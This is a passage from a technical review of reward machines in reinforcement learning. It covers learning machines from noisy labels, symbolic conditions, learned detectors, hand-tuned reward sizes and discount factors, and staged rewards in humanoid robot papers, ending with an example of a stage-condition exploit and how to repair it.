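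General-purpose models may reduce the need for labels. When the researchers gave GPT-4o pictures of Traffic Light and asked for the colour of the car's square, Naive and IBU estimated the machine state nearly as accurately from its answers as from the outputs of detectors trained on true labels. The test used only recorded trajectories, and nobody trained a policy with GPT-4o as the detector.

### Learning a machine from noisy labels

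JIRP and ISA, which learn machines from clean labels, search for a new machine whenever a trace contradicts the current one. With noisy labels, they would keep changing the machine to fit sensor errors. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) introduced PROB-IRM, which can leave some traces unexplained. The first version used tabular methods in gridworlds. The 2026 version uses PPO, so it also works with continuous states.

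PROB-IRM learns a machine as follows:

1. Record the probability of every event at every step of an episode, along with whether the episode ended in success, failure or neither.
2. Draw ten label sequences from these probabilities. An event with a probability of 65% appears in about two thirds of them.
3. Give each distinct sequence a penalty that grows with the number of times it came up. The weights also keep rare outcomes, such as early successes, from getting lost among the others.
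4. Use ILASP, the program behind ISA, to find the machine with the lowest total of its own size and the penalties of the sequences it gets wrong.

Suppose one more edge adds 6 to the machine's size. ILASP leaves the edge out and treats the sequences that need it as noise if their total penalty is 5, but adds it if more such sequences raise the total to 7.

The agent also needs a new rule for when to search again. After each episode, PROB-IRM compares the final belief with the actual outcome. If the average mismatch exceeds a threshold, it runs a new search and keeps the result only if the total is lower than before. The policy then restarts from scratch. In theory this loop may never settle. For example, if the task is to visit either A or B, the learner can alternate between a machine that accepts only A and one that accepts only B. But the switches become rarer over time. In the paper's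 example, the first few searches are two episodes apart, the tenth comes seven episodes after the ninth, and the hundredth comes about 500 million episodes after the ninety-ninth.

The main tests set a noisy detector's confidence, the probability that an alarm is correct, at 100%, 90% or 80%. Because events are rare, even 80% confidence requires an accurate detector. With coffee on two of 108 squares, the detector has to be right 99.5% of the time, and it would still have about a 38% chance of giving at least one false alarm in 100 steps. Only the detector for the first event was noisy, except in the task where coffee and mail can come in either order, where both detectors were.

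*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* reports these results, with ISA and recurrent PPO as baselines:

| Task | PROB-IRM | ISA with noisy labels | Recurrent PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office: coffee | as good as a hand-written machine | much worse than with clean labels | never reliable |
| Office: coffee and mail | as good as a hand-written machine | much worse than with clean labels | fails |
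| Office: A, B, C, D | succeeds at 100% and 90%, worse at 80% | does not converge | fails |
| Water world: red, green, blue | close to a hand-written machine | much worse than with clean labels | learns much more slowly |
| Water world: red before green, blue at any time | as good as a hand-written machine | much worse than with clean labels | succeeds, but learns more slowly |
| Water world: red, green, blue, cyan | succeeds at every level | fails even with clean labels | fails |

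The agents with hand-written machines also used beliefs, so the first column shows only the effect of having to learn the machine. In the office, learning the machine mostly added training time. ISA failed in the last row because the experiment gave it many conflicting traces at once and its search ran out of time, and noise had little to do with it.

At 80% confidence, agents could learn to visit up to three places in order. Performance began to fall at four places and dropped sharply at five, because few successful traces were free of errors. The search took more than a quarter of the total running time, on average, for the A, B, C, D task at this confidence level.

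When all the detectors in the coffee task were noisy, PROB-IRM did better than the hand-written machine. False alarms gradually raised the belief that the task was over, and the program ends an episode once that belief reaches 50%. The belief rose more slowly with the machine PROB-IRM had learned. A machine that describes the task correctly is therefore not always the best one to run on noisy labels. In another test, the detectors were simple classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. Neither machine performed as well as possible, and the learned one did slightly worse than the hand-written one.

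PROB-IRM uses the same belief formula as IBU, so it has the same problem with repeated errors. If the agent stays on a square for three steps and its detector gives the same 65% probability of coffee each time, its belief that it has coffee rises from 65% to 88% and then 96%. The 2026 paper reports that the problem had little practical effect in its tests. The designer still has to supply the detectors, their error rates and a reliable signal of success or failure.

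The 2022 extension of JIRP for partially known semantics rounds each event probability to yes or no and improves its estimates of the events as the agent revisits states. Its reliance on revisits makes it hard to apply in continuous environments, where an agent almost never returns to exactly the same state.

### Conditions on raw observations

A designer may not need separate detectors if the observation already contains the relevant quantities. In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, Krug and Neider (2026) give each edge of the machine a fixed reward and a condition written as a formula over the observation, such as 5 ≤ x < 6 and 5 ≤ y < 6. In the HalfCheetah shuttle task, the edge from u₀ to u₁ could have the formula x ≥ 10.

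QSRM, a version of QRM, updates every machine state from each step, as QRM does. With the same random seeds, the two gave identical results, because a formula on an edge does the same job as a labelling function. QSRM's advantage is convenience, since it runs on any standard environment that outputs an observation and a reward. It doesn't help with camera images, because nobody can write "the robot is holding coffee" as a few inequalities over pixels.

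A second method, LSRM, learns the machine from observations and rewards. Like JIRP, it collects counterexamples and uses a solver to find the smallest machine that fits them all. The user can supply a list of candidate formulas or only a template, such as a box whose bounds the solver also finds.

Krug and Neider tested both methods on two office tasks, each with discrete and continuous positions, and on a version of Mountain Car in which the car has to climb the hill on the right, return to the valley and almost stop, then climb the hill on the left. QSRM and LSRM learned optimal policies in the discrete office and good but suboptimal ones in the continuous environments. DQN did worse, even with the last 100 observations as input. In the continuous office, the machine that LSRM learned from a template differed slightly from the true one, but in the example they examine, its bounds were within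 about 0.002 of the correct values, where each square is one unit wide.

QSRM needs a complete machine from the user. LSRM needs the formulas or a template, a limit on the number of formulas per machine state, and an environment that already gives the right rewards. It also has to reproduce those rewards exactly, so it would fail on HalfCheetah's torque penalty, as JIRP does. Scale may also be a problem, because a box over two quantities, as in these tests, has four unknown bounds, while a box over all 18 of HalfCheetah's positions and velocities would have 36. Noise can still cause errors when formulas are used, because a wrong position reading near a boundary can put the machine in the wrong state.

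### Detectors learned from labelled examples

Another option is to learn the detectors first and use them for many tasks. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) train a network to predict labels, using recorded trajectories in which every step is correctly labelled. They can then run any reward machine that uses the same propositions on the network's predictions. The agent trains on the resulting rewards and never receives the true rewards.

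The same recordings also provide a dense reward. For each proposition and its negation, a second network estimates how soon the agent could make it true. If that takes k steps, the value is γᵏ. To estimate the value for a formula, the method takes the minimum over parts joined by "and" and the maximum over parts joined by "or". The potential in environment state s and machine state u is then

Φ(s, u) = max over edges out of u of [ V_φ(s) × (r + γ v(u′)) ]

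where φ is the edge's formula, V_φ(s) its estimated value, r its reward and v(u′) the value of the next machine state, which comes from a variant of Camacho and colleagues' value iteration. Unlike a potential over machine states alone, this one rises as the agent approaches the next event.

The estimates can be far off. Suppose the agent needs a red triangle. The nearest red object is a circle two steps away, the nearest triangle is green and three steps away, and the nearest red triangle is ten steps away. With γ = 0.97, the method estimates the value as the smaller of 0.97² and 0.97³, which is 0.91, but the true value is 0.97¹⁰ = 0.74.

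Li and colleagues tested the method in GeoGrid, an 8 × 8 gridworld of coloured shapes, and DrawerWorld, a simulated robot gripper with two drawers and three boxes. The recordings were 5,000 random runs in GeoGrid and 350 runs in DrawerWorld in which a person controlled the robot. All policies trained with PPO, and the scores below use the true labels:

| Task | Best recording | Full method | Without shaping |
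|---|---|---|---|
| GeoGrid: three triangles in order | 1 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| GeoGrid: the same, repeated | 3 | 5.36 | 4.68 |
| GeoGrid: all six objects in colour order | 1 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| GeoGrid: three colours in order, avoiding triangles | 1 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| DrawerWorld: hold up the red box | 736 | 1,538 | 0 |
| DrawerWorld: uncover and lift the green box | 1 | 0.61 | 0 |

The full method also beat every recording at picking up all three boxes in order, a task none of them completed. Shaping from the machine state alone scored zero on the DrawerWorld tasks, where random movement almost never opens a drawer or lifts a box.

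The full method differs from standard shaping only in that it adds Φ(s′, u′) − Φ(s, u) without multiplying the first term by γ. Omitting γ gives up part of the theoretical guarantee, but it worked significantly better in every case. It also removes the penalty for slow progress that Müller and Kudenko found in continuous potentials.

One baseline used a single network to predict the reward for each whole task. In DrawerWorld, its agent earned high predicted rewards but almost none according to the true labels. Learned detectors could fail in the same way, but with the full method, agents that improved their predicted rewards also improved their true ones. None of the baselines used a hand-tuned dense reward, so there is no comparison with a weighted-sum reward here either.

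The user still has to choose the propositions, write the machine and supply the labels. The GeoGrid recordings alone contain 500,000 labelled steps. Li and colleagues produced their labels with a hand-written function that reads the simulator's state. A real robot has no simulator state to read, so people or another model would have to label its recordings.

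## What still has to be tuned by hand, and how practice in 2026 mixes the two

Even with a correct machine and reliable detectors, a designer still has to choose numbers. The published machines for simulated robots include these:

| Machine | Sizes of rewards | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah shuttle | 1,000 per lap and a weight on the squared torques | positions of A and B |
| HalfCheetah shuttle with HRM | the same, plus a bonus and a penalty for training the options | positions of A and B |
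| Quadruped gaits, 2021 | 10,000 for a change of pose and 0.001 for energy | a foot counts as lifted at 5 centimetres |
| Quadruped gaits, 2024 | a multiplier of 1,000 and eight weights | 6 to 12 steps between pose changes |

Some of these numbers are easier to choose than weights because they are physical quantities, such as ROGER's limit on body roll and the 5-centimetre threshold in DeFazio and Zhang's 2021 machine. An engineer can choose the threshold by looking at the ground the robot has to cross.

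The energy weight of 0.001 is harder to interpret. If all 12 joints ran at their torque limits and turned at 5 radians per second, the robot would use 400 watts, and the penalty would be 0.4 per step, or 40 over a full episode of 100 steps. A single pose change while moving 2 centimetres adds about 200, so energy use would hardly affect the total reward even if its weight were doubled.

### What a lap is worth

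For HalfCheetah, the result of the same comparison depends heavily on the lap reward. With Gymnasium's usual penalty weight of 0.1, the robot loses at most 0.6 per step, or 600 in an episode of 1,000 steps. One lap earns 1,000, so an extra lap always outweighs any saving of effort, and effort matters only when two policies complete the same number of laps.

Suppose the robot could run nine laps at full strength or six at half strength (invented figures, but close to the lap counts in the experiments). Its total reward, without discounting, would be:

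| Reward per lap | Nine laps at full strength | Six laps at half strength | Standing still | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8,400 | 5,850 | 0 | run hard |
| 100 | 300 | 450 | 0 | run gently |
| 10 | −510 | −90 | 0 | stand still |

All three rows use the same machine, with the same two states and edges. Changing only the lap reward produces three different behaviours. The best choice changes from standing to running gently at a lap reward of 25, and from running gently to running hard at 150.

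Discounting also moves these points, because each lap's reward comes after the effort. With γ = 0.99 and no time limit, the robot's behavior changes at rewards of about 65 and 173 per lap. At 50 per lap it would stand still, although it would run if future rewards counted in full.

### Which trade-offs remain

A reward machine doesn't need the numbers that a weighted sum uses to express order and memory. In the coffee task, for example, nobody has to choose the size of a bonus for picking up coffee. A machine can also switch off the reward terms for walking when a robot reaches an object, so they don't interfere with the terms for grasping.

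Within each stage, the designer still has to decide how to weight speed, effort and a natural gait against one another. Toro Icarte and colleagues suggest, as future work, a way to avoid setting these weights by hand. A person would define the machine's stages, and inverse reinforcement learning would infer each stage's reward function from demonstrations.

Safety margins also still have to be tuned by hand, even when the machine has an explicit prohibition. Suppose the agent can deliver coffee in 10 steps with a 5% risk of breaking a decoration, or in 12 steps with no risk. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the risky route is worth 0.95 × 0.9⁹ = 0.37 and the safe one 0.9¹¹ = 0.31, so the agent takes the risky route. With γ = 0.99, the values are 0.87 and 0.90, so it takes the safe one. The agent will accept a risk of up to 19% to save two steps in the first case, and up to 2% in the second.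 The designer therefore sets a safety margin by choosing the discount factor, perhaps without realising it.

### Gated terms and stages in CoorDex

Several recent humanoid projects combine stages with weighted sums of reward terms, although they don't present their rewards as reward machines. An early example, *Embracing Bulky Objects with Humanoid Robots* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), describes a robot that hugs a bulky object and carries it away. When the robot comes within 0.35 metres of the object, carrying terms replace most of the walking terms, while penalties for jerky movement apply throughout. The policy receives the distance to the object, so it can tell which terms apply without a separate stage input.

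A designer who switches reward terms also has to balance the total reward before and after the switch. As printed, the walking reward can exceed 2 just outside the 0.35-metre zone but is always 1 inside it. The terms for carrying and arm position have to make up the difference, or the robot would earn more by stopping just short of the object.

*CoorDex* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with a five-fingered hand on three tasks: grasping a bottle while walking past it, opening a fridge while stepping backwards, and picking up a cube and turning around with it.

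The bottle task uses 22 weighted terms and no stages, but some of the terms apply only when the current situation meets a condition. The robot counts as grasping if its fingertips are on average less than 10 centimetres from the bottle and at least two of them, including the thumb, press on something with more than 1 newton of force. It can earn the terms for lifting the bottle and carrying it forwards, each with a weight of 100, only while it counts as grasping. In the fridge task, the robot earns the reward for opening the door only while a fingertip is touching the fridge.

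Most of these tests depend only on the present, so a reward machine with one state could represent them. An exception is the term for a sustained grasp, which grows for 1.5 seconds (90 control steps) as the robot holds the bottle. The policy's inputs don't include how long the robot has held it, but this probably does little harm, since the robot should keep holding the bottle regardless.

The cube task has three explicit stages (approach, grasp and lift, turn), each with its own weighted terms. Completing a stage earns 500 and finishing the task earns 1,000. The policy receives the current stage as an input, as it would on the cross-product. This resembles a chain-shaped reward machine, but the robot can never return to an earlier stage, even if it drops the cube while turning.

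The stages also help with exploration. The training program saves snapshots of the simulator when the robot enters the second or third stage, and later starts some episodes from those snapshots. CRM couldn't provide the same experience, because relabeling a step as part of the turning stage doesn't put a cube in the robot's hand.

The robot succeeded in 55% of bottle episodes, 66% of fridge episodes and 89% of cube episodes. The tasks differ and only the cube task used snapshots, so its higher success rate isn't evidence that stages work better than gated terms. Li and colleagues also didn't test their rewards without the gates or stages.

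### Stages that follow a clock in ViLoMan

In *ViLoMan* (Tian, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a G1 robot learns to walk up to a door and close it. A first policy, the teacher, learns to imitate recorded motions using a reward with 34 weighted terms. Some terms, such as matching the recorded posture, apply throughout. Others apply only while the robot is walking, preparing for contact or closing the door. For instance, the term for matching the door's recorded angle has a weight of 18 and applies only while the robot is closing the door.

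Using stages hasn't made this list of weights shorter or simpler. Its largest weight is 36 million times its smallest, while the ratio in the weighted sum from *HORIZON* is 20 million.

The stage depends on the current frame of the recorded motion, not on what the robot has done. A reward machine that reads events would wait for the robot to reach the door, whereas this reward switches to closing the door at a fixed time. If a push delayed the robot, the door-closing rewards would start while it was still walking. But the robot can't trigger the next stage early by meeting a condition in an unintended way.

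The teacher policy receives the current stage as an input, but the student policy, which runs on the real robot, does not. The student learns to copy the teacher's actions using only a depth camera and the robot's own joint and motion sensors. It can usually infer the next action from the view of the door, whereas the quadruped in the gait experiments had no such visual cue.

In simulation, the teacher closed 85% of the test doors and the student 78%. The student succeeded in 32 of 40 trials with a real door. Removing the camera images lowered its success rate in simulation to 34%. This fits the idea that the images reveal the stage, but they also show where the door is. Tian and colleagues don't compare their reward with one that has the same terms but no stages.

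### Stages and weights from a search in InterEvolve

*InterEvolve* (Xu, Bian and colleagues, 2026) automates both the stages and the weights. It describes a task as an ordered list of stages, each with reward code and a condition for moving to the next. A language model writes the list and revises it based on how simulated robots behave. For each version, the optimiser CMA-ES tunes the weights and thresholds by sampling many settings, testing them in simulation and moving towards those that score best.

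The robot's controller stays fixed, so the system can test a new reward without training a new policy. The controller takes as input a vector that specifies the kind of behaviour to produce. To compute this vector, the system scores a large set of recorded situations with the current stage's reward and averages their learned representations, weighting high-scoring situations most heavily. The vector therefore changes with the stage, though the controller never receives the stage number.

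Each stage in this design produces its own vector, so nobody has to decide, as in CoorDex, how large the bonus for finishing a stage should be compared with the rewards inside it. But the vector reflects only the current stage's reward, so the controller may behave like HRM's short-sighted options and finish a stage in a position that makes the next one harder. The language model would then have to add a term that rewards preparing for the next stage.

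The tests covered eight kinds of task, such as carrying a box at different heights, tipping it onto another face or pushing it through a gate:

| Reward program | Success rate |
|---|---|
| human-written | 8.0% |
| human-written, with tuned numbers | 18.0% |
| language model's first draft | 32.2% |
| language model's first draft, with tuned numbers | 34.6% |
| full search | 86.5% |
| full search, limited to one stage | 44.7% |
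| full search, without tuned numbers | 51.6% |

The last three rows are the most direct evidence in these humanoid papers that stages and weights both matter. Limiting the search to one stage lowered the result by 42 percentage points, and leaving the numbers untuned lowered it by 35. Tuning alone didn't help either fixed program much, so better weights couldn't compensate for the wrong stages or terms.

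The optimiser needs separate success criteria to tune against. A program writes these once for each request, with help from a language model, and they then stay fixed so that the search can't make the task easier. Someone still has to check that they describe the right outcome. A robot that stood still met 49% of the criteria on average, though it never met all of them at once.

The main differences between these designs and a reward machine are:

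| Design | What starts the next stage | Can the robot return to an earlier stage? | Does the policy see the stage? | Who sets the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toro Icarte and colleagues: HalfCheetah shuttle | reaching A or B | yes, on every lap | yes | designer |
| Zheng and colleagues: carrying an object | distance to the object | yes | only through the distance | designer |
| Li and colleagues: CoorDex cube task | events | no | yes | designer |
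| Tian and colleagues: ViLoMan | time in the recorded motion | no | in training only | designer |
| Xu and colleagues: InterEvolve | events or elapsed time | no | through the vector | optimiser |

### An exploit and its repair

A correctly built machine can still describe the wrong task. For example, a designer can forget to penalise a side effect, and the agent may find an unintended way to collect the reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues say that reward machines don't generally solve this problem, although they may make it easier to specify tasks that unfold over time.

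The stages of CoorDex's cube task show how this could happen. Take only the stage conditions and the rewards for completing them:

| Stage | Condition for moving on | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| approach | open hand above the cube | grasp | 500 |
| grasp | cube gripped and raised by 10 centimetres | turn | 500 |
| turn | robot within 0.4 radian (23 degrees) of the target direction | end | 1,000 |

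The last condition doesn't mention the cube, so a robot could lift the cube, let go and still meet the condition by turning around empty-handed. Suppose turning carefully with the cube takes 180 steps and turning without it takes 60. With γ = 0.99, the final reward, discounted to the moment of lifting, is worth about 164 to a robot that keeps the cube and about 547 to one that drops it.

CoorDex's full reward discourages this with further terms for keeping the cube raised and held, with a combined weight of 70. CoorDex's test of success also includes a grasp and a lift. The trained robot dropped the cube in only 10% of episodes. But CoorDex relies partly on weights to enforce a rule that the stage condition could include directly.

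To repair the machine, replace its last row with these two:

| Stage | Condition for moving on | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| turn | cube gripped and raised, and robot within 0.4 radian of the target direction | end | 1,000 |
| turn | cube no longer gripped | approach | −1,000 |

The negative reward stops the robot from earning another 1,000 each time it drops the cube and picks it up again. Each round adds up to zero, and dropping the cube always leaves the robot worse off because the loss comes before the robot can earn the two bonuses again. The designer should also require the grip to be absent for several steps, or a brief sensor error could send the machine back to the start.

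The repair still depends on what "gripped" means. CoorDex's test for this task requires only that one fingertip be within 8 centimetres of the cube and that a fingertip register contact. A cube balanced on the back of the hand might pass. The machine's rules would then be correct, but the proposition "gripped" would be true even though the hand was not gripping the cube.

### Checking one edge at a time

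The strongest argument for reward machines here is that a person can look for such mistakes before training. The cube task has three conditions, and a designer can check whether the robot could satisfy each one without doing what was intended. A weight of 15 for turning towards the target can't be checked this way, because its effect depends on all the other weights. Software can also search a reward machine for loops that earn a positive reward, like the one in the Meta-World machine.

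InterEvolve gives some indirect evidence that separate stages make rewards easier to repair. After each round, the language model receives a report on which criteria failed and what happened in each stage. The search reached 86.5% success when the model could edit the existing program, but only 69% when it had to rewrite the program from scratch every round. This shows that targeted edits help a language model, but people may not benefit in the same way.

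These experiments also don't show that people specify tasks better with reward machines than with weights. The human-written programs in InterEvolve did badly even though they used the same format as the generated ones. The studies by Booth and colleagues and by Muslimani and colleagues measured how well people set reward values or weights, but no participant wrote a reward machine. A direct test would have two groups of designers specify the same task in the same amount of time, one with a weighted sum and the other with a reward machine, and compare how the trained robots behave.
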